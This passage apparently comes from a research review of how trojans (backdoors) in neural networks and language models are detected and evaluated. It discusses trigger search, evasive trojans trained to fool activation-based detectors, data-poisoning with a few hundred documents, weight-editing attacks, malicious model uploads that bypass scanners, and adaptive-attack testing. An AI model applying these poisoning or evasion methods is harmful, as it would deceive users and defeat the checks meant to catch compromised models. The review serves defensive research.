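
### Looking for the trigger

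Unlike the 2022 detection track, several recent studies start with a model that is assumed or suspected to have a trojan and measure how well a defender can find its trigger. This task resembles the 2022 contest on recovering patches, in which even the best team did poorly.

For *ToxScreen*, the largest of these studies, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 trojaned models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The trojans make a model answer harmful requests, label dangerous text as safe, write negatively about everything, or write negatively about one named person. The defender knows which behaviour to worry about and has the weights, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

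Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a trigger. They found strings that made the model misbehave, but these were ordinary jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get around a model's safety training whether or not anyone planted a trojan. A much simpler method did better by testing about 24,000 single tokens on about 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17.

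However, Hughes and colleagues themselves put the real trigger into the list of candidates. Their method therefore shows that a trigger stands out once someone tries it, but recognizing a trigger is easier than finding one. An exhaustive search is realistic for a single token but not for a phrase, since 24,000 tokens make 576 million pairs.

The ranking also fails when a model is easy to manipulate even without the trigger. In one safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also changed the label from unsafe to safe. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that such fragility is itself suspicious, which may be true, but poor safety training could also cause it.

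They also suggest watching for changes in truthfulness, because some trojans shifted scores on the TruthfulQA test by up to 10%. They measured those shifts against a clean model trained the same way, which their defender doesn't have.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 conference abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of this benchmark, reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none could reliably reveal the trojan. So a defender may be able to reject a model without learning what is wrong with it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that are ideas, such as the year being 2028, and told the defender in advance what the trojan does. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

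### Attackers who adapt

Haselhorst and colleagues are among the few who tested their method against an attacker who knows it. They train a public model they trust to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The prompts on which the two models then differ most should be close to the trigger.

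One of the trojans makes a model quote Voldemort when a user is obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts and placed the relevant groups near the top. It scored 0.74 on a scale where a perfect top ten scores 1 and a random order averages 0.01. Across eight trojaned models, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.74.

This measures how useful the ranking is to someone already reading it, which is again a different task from the 2022 competition's. A clean model would also have a top ten, and the scores don't show how an auditor would tell the two lists apart. The pool of prompts may also help the method slightly. A language model wrote the pool without being told about any trojan, but the researchers added some groups close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them.

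Haselhorst and colleagues' attacker knows the detection method but not the defender's prompts or random seed. While planting the trojan, the attacker penalizes differences between his model's activations and the public model's, much as the 2022 organizers' matching loss did for image networks. Haselhorst and colleagues report that he couldn't hide the trojan without weakening it. This is encouraging, but they tested only one attack, which the defenders designed.

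In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) report a reversal like the one in 2022. Trojans trained to evade detectors that read a model's activations did evade them, but a redesigned dataset restored detection.

Hughes and colleagues also found that making trojans evasive in language models can lower their ASR or ruin the model. They trained some trojaned models to keep their activations and outputs on clean prompts close to the original model's. Trojans that make a model answer harmful requests had an average ASR of about 9% under this constraint, compared with 39% for similar trojans without it. Trojans that make a model write negatively had an average ASR of about 68% in the smaller models, but every attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model ruined it. Evasive image trojans in 2022 kept a high ASR. The difference may be due more to tuning than to the type of model,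 because Hughes and colleagues reused settings that worked on smaller models, while contestants in 2022 had months to refine theirs.

They measured whether these evasive trojans worked but did not measure whether detectors caught them. Their collection would allow a test much closer to the 2022 final round. It would also add the control for extra training that the 2022 competition lacked, because they trained a clean model for each configuration on the same data minus the poisoned examples. The collection averages about 130 trojaned models per underlying model, which should be enough to train a weight classifier like Huster and colleagues' and then score it on the evasive models.

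## Real attackers and the evaluations that would measure them

Whether a detector has to withstand evasive trojans depends on the attacker. Adding an evasion objective requires control over training, which many plausible attackers don't have.

### What different attackers control

The weakest attacker can only slip altered examples into data that someone else will train on. Reese and colleagues describe one way to do this. Large collections such as ImageNet are sometimes spread over many web domains, some of which expire. An attacker who buys an expired domain can change the files it serves, and developers who still trust the address will download them.

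This attacker can't add a term to the training loss or run a detector on the network during training, but he can still choose his examples to evade detection. *BELT* defeated Neural Cleanse with narrow triggers that needed only altered data. He could also practise on his own network, but he would have to guess how the victim will train the real one.

Someone who redistributes models has much more freedom. He downloads a public network, trains it further, and uploads it under a similar name. He can train with any loss, run every published detector on the result, and release it only once it passes. He may not need much data either. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that writes a trojan into a language model's weights using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%. But the original network is public, so a defender who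 identifies it can subtract its weights from those of the uploaded copy.

A supplier who builds the network from scratch controls all of this, as well as the architecture and the random numbers, so he could use the constructions from the proofs. Reese and colleagues excluded architectural trojans from TrojAI because a buyer can fairly easily compare a network's structure with the published design.

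The 2022 evasive track let contestants control the whole training process. Mazeika and colleagues expect detection to be used in practice to scan model-sharing libraries, where the attacker would be a redistributor or an unknown publisher. TrojAI assumed the attacker was a supplier hired to build the network, and also considered redistributors. A supplier would have more access than a data poisoner, but TrojAI's organizers planted most of their trojans by altering training data. Reese and colleagues leave the study of triggers that adapt to defences for future research.

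The organizers came closest to adapting to detectors when they designed a round of Android malware classifiers. To make the round difficult, they tested existing detectors on several attacks. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the attacks. Comparing attacks by their detection scores is a much weaker form of adaptation than training a network against the detector.

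### What researchers have found in public repositories

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker hiding a trojan in a network's weights and releasing it to harm users. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Tests of TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The best-known tampered upload, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration by researchers, who relied on users mistaking the upload's name for a trusted source's.

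The tests of public models offer only limited reassurance, because TrojAI's detectors often did poorly on networks unlike those they were trained on. Suppose a detector catches one in five of the trojans that real attackers make, and its misses are independent. If a collection of models contained ten such trojans, the detector would miss all ten about 11% of the time.

These repositories do contain malicious models, but in the documented cases the harm comes from program code packed into the model file. Many such files use pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as somebody opens them. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the victim's computer. The security company ReversingLabs found them and named the technique nullifAI.

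In March 2026, an upload disguised as the language model Qwen2 also opened a reverse shell. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), users downloaded it 108 times in three days. It contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte payload, so a trojan detector would have had no network to score. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) also reports malware from Hugging Face, including a reverse shell controlled from a server on Amazon's cloud. The two reports may describe the same upload.

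The word "backdoor" adds to the confusion. JFrog, another security company, wrote about Hugging Face models with a "silent backdoor", but *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites JFrog's research as an example of code that runs when the file loads. *Model-as-a-Trojan* points out that the repositories' scanners look only for such code. It goes too far in claiming that nothing can distinguish a trojan in the weights from an ordinary capability until the trigger appears, since Microsoft's scanner found most of the trojans in its own test models without being given their triggers.

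The malware cases show that repository attackers adapt to fixed defences. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, uses a blacklist of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs reports that Picklescan didn't flag the nullifAI models, and that other researchers had found functions missing from the blacklist that could also run code. The fake Qwen2 used an old file format that security researchers had already documented as a way to bypass the scanners. But looking up a known bypass takes far less work than training an evasive network, so these cases don't show that the same attackers would train one.

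Other incidents involve the training process but no known trigger. Spammers have tried to gradually shift what Gmail's filter accepts. An intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model's training, although Reese and colleagues note that few details are public.

The record is therefore very thin. Attackers may prefer malicious code because it gives them control of a computer immediately, whereas a trojan is useless until someone deploys the network and the attacker can send it the trigger. Or they may have planted trojans that nobody has noticed. Repositories routinely scan for malicious code but rarely for trojans, so they would find mostly malicious code even if both were common. We can't tell from the record how many public networks are trojaned, which triggers attackers would choose, or whether they would bother to make their trojans evasive.

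### How few poisoned documents suffice

Even the weakest attacker may have an easier task than researchers thought. Earlier work on language models assumed that this attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned or on the absolute number of poisoned samples.

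They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more clean data, while the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500. The trojan was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

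The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when it used 250 documents, but failed when it used 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data didn't weaken the trojan.

The pattern also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. Triggers that only resembled the real one mostly failed to set off the behavior, so an attacker can implant a fairly specific trojan by poisoning data alone.

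The study doesn't show that a real attack on a commercial model would work. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining trojans survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant, and they say they demonstrate no end-to-end attack. In a separate experiment with a trojan that switched a model's language from English to German, further training on clean data slowly lowered the ASR. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a more complicated one might need more documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to much bigger ones.

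The study also leaves detection to future work, so it shows how easily someone can plant a trojan but not how well that trojan would evade detectors. Existing test sets may not show this either. In TrojAI's 2024 round on detecting trojans in large language models, poisoned examples made up 1% or 2% of the fine-tuning data. These rates aren't directly comparable with the study's, because fine-tuning uses far less data than training from scratch, but the earlier tests of ABS showed that a lower poisoning rate alone can make a detector fail.

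### What an evaluation has to fix

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on adversarial examples, defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt again. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to a test set. A researcher who uses its result to improve the defence needs a new attack to evaluate the new version.

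Either the attacker or the defender can move last. A redistributor can download a published detector and train against it. A data poisoner has to act earlier, and Souly and colleagues point out that the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A repository that rescans old uploads with new detectors also moves after the attacker, although users may already have downloaded a trojaned network by then. An evaluation should therefore report scores both before and after the defender retrains, since the two differed greatly for MNTD.

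An evaluation should also state what each side knows and what resources it has. The number of labelled networks a defender has from the same attacker matters a great deal, and in practice it will usually be zero. The attacker's resources include computing time and the number of times they can check their network against the detector. In 2022, Mazeika and colleagues banned competitors from training extra trojaned networks for their detectors, so that teams with more computers would have no unfair advantage. This made the contest fairer, but real defenders face no such ban, so the scores may understate what a well-funded defender could do.

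Another choice is how reliably a trojan must work. The 2022 evasive track required an ASR of 97%, and TrojAI's 2024 detection round for large language models required 95%. An attacker who can use the trigger repeatedly may accept a much lower rate. If the trigger works 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success.

Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's evaluators also ran detectors on trojans that had fallen short of the required ASR. In a round of question-answering networks, the median AUROC fell by less than five points, even though most of these trojans were far weaker than the official ones. In the language-model round, four detectors had perfect AUROCs on the official test set of 12 models, but on 12 models with weaker trojans their scores varied widely, and the lowest was about chance. Sets this small give only rough estimates, but the results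 show that a minimum ASR can exclude attacks that a detector would miss.

Competitors should also face at least one attack procedure for which they have no labelled examples, which TrojAI's holdout sets did not provide.

Finally, an evaluation needs worst-case scores as well as averages. It can start by reporting the lowest average for any attack method, but an attacker may do better by choosing a method separately for each trojan. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends something similar for images, where the tester runs several attacks on each image and counts the most successful one.

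Suppose two methods can each plant any given trojan, and a detector catches 80% of the networks made by either, so the lowest average detection rate across methods is 80%. If the misses are independent, the detector catches both versions of a trojan only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. An attacker who can test both versions against the detector and release one that it misses will escape 36% of the time instead of 20%.

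The table compares the two competitions on these points.

| | 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves last | The detectors, in both the evasive track and the final round | The detectors, within each round |
| What the attacker knows | The evasive track's three detectors, but not the finalists' detectors | Results from earlier rounds, with little sign of use for evasion |
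| What the defender knows | 1,000 labelled networks from the detection track, none made with NJUST's method | Labelled networks from the same round, from 1,656 in one round to two in another |
| Who may retrain | MNTD, on each submission to the evasive track; no attacker after the final round | Detector teams, in every round; no attacker in response to a particular detector |
| Budget | 200 networks and five final submissions per evasive team; no extra trojaned networks for training detectors | One submission about every 12 hours |
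| Withheld attack procedures | Yes, in the final round | Not within a round; tests across rounds come closest |
| Scores | Average AUROC; the evasive track used the highest of three, with a flaw that rewarded values below 50% | Average cross-entropy, later average AUROC; analysis by type of trojan afterwards |

Neither competition let attackers respond to the best detectors. If a follow-up did, its organizers would have to decide in advance when to stop, since either side could ask for another turn.

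### False alarms when trojans are rare

An adaptive test would not settle where to set the detection threshold. Suppose a detector flags none of 500 clean networks, the number in the 2022 final round. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. With 95% confidence, the test therefore shows only that the rate is no higher than about 0.6%.

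Suppose one model in 10,000 is trojaned, a share invented for this example because nobody knows the real one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, the detector would flag about 60 of the 9,999 clean models. Even if it also caught the trojaned one, a flagged model would have less than a 2% chance of containing a trojan. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites a count of about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. At the same rates, there would be about 170 trojaned models and 10,000 false alarms.

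The true false-alarm rate might be far lower, but showing this takes many more clean networks. A tester would need roughly 30,000 clean networks without a single false alarm to establish a rate of at most one in 10,000, or about one false alarm per trojan. The main TrojAI datasets contain 19,264 models, about half of them clean. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the clean models, its true rate could still be as high as about three false alarms per trojan.

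These calculations also assume that the clean networks in the test resemble those people publish. That assumption can fail badly, as it did when MNTD was tested on networks trained for longer. Reese and colleagues call false alarms a major issue throughout TrojAI. One cause was "natural trojans", shortcuts that clean networks learn on their own, like the antlers that ABS found.

A repository could give flagged models a slower second check. If that check wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, independently of the first, the 60 false alarms would fall to three. But if both checks used trigger inversion, the same natural trojan might cause both to flag a clean model, and the second check would help much less.

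### The precedent of adversarial examples

Researchers who study adversarial examples have already had a similar dispute about testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) write in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, citing Carlini and Wagner, that almost no defences had been through an adaptive test in 2017. The share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020.

Defences have failed even after their inventors tested them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Almost all the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues offered to share their results, the inventors of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

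The inventors' tests failed for reasons that also apply to tests of trojan detectors. Many reused an attack designed for an earlier defence and didn't adapt it to the new one. The test of six "evade-adaptive" attacks in *Isolate Trigger* has the same weakness. Other tests used attacks that optimized a poor measure of success, so an attack could fail even if it optimized that measure perfectly. The penalty in *Assimilation Matters* may have this problem.

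Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried. But no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences, and the researchers conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A competition therefore needs people with a reason to break each detector, preferably not the people who built it, because adding one standard "adaptive attack" to the test set can't solve the problem.

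The precedent of adversarial examples only partly applies to trojans. Someone attacking an image classifier moves last, because he alters the input after the defence is in place, whereas a trojaned network exists before the defender examines it. Studies of adversarial examples also usually define the worst case exactly by limiting how much the attacker may change an image, but no comparable limit covers the ways an attacker could train a trojaned network.

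Testing a trojan detector also takes more computation than altering an image, because it requires training many new networks rather than making a series of small adjustments. Adaptive attacks broke the 13 defences, but the 2022 competition ended after the defenders succeeded, without a round of such attacks on their detectors.

### What fixed test sets are good for

Fixed test sets make detectors comparable. Every team on a TrojAI leaderboard was scored on the same networks, and researchers can test new methods on the publicly released networks years later. When the attacker adapts to the detector, the score depends partly on the attacker's skill and effort, so a detector with a higher score may have been tested against a weaker attacker.

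Fixed benchmarks are also easier to reuse. Training the networks takes a lot of compute, but the organizers have to do it only once. An adaptive evaluation needs new networks for every detector and people to design the attacks. It may also produce better attacks for others to copy. Mazeika and colleagues limited the evasive track to small networks partly for this reason, although they argue that defenders are better off knowing about serious attacks.

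A fixed test set roughly measures how well a detector catches attackers who don't adapt, provided that it includes the attacks they would use. Many data poisoners wouldn't adapt, since they can't see how the finished network scores. Neither would anyone who copies a published attack without checking which detectors catch it.

A poor result on a fixed test set is also enough to rule out a detector as the only defence, with no need for an adaptive test.
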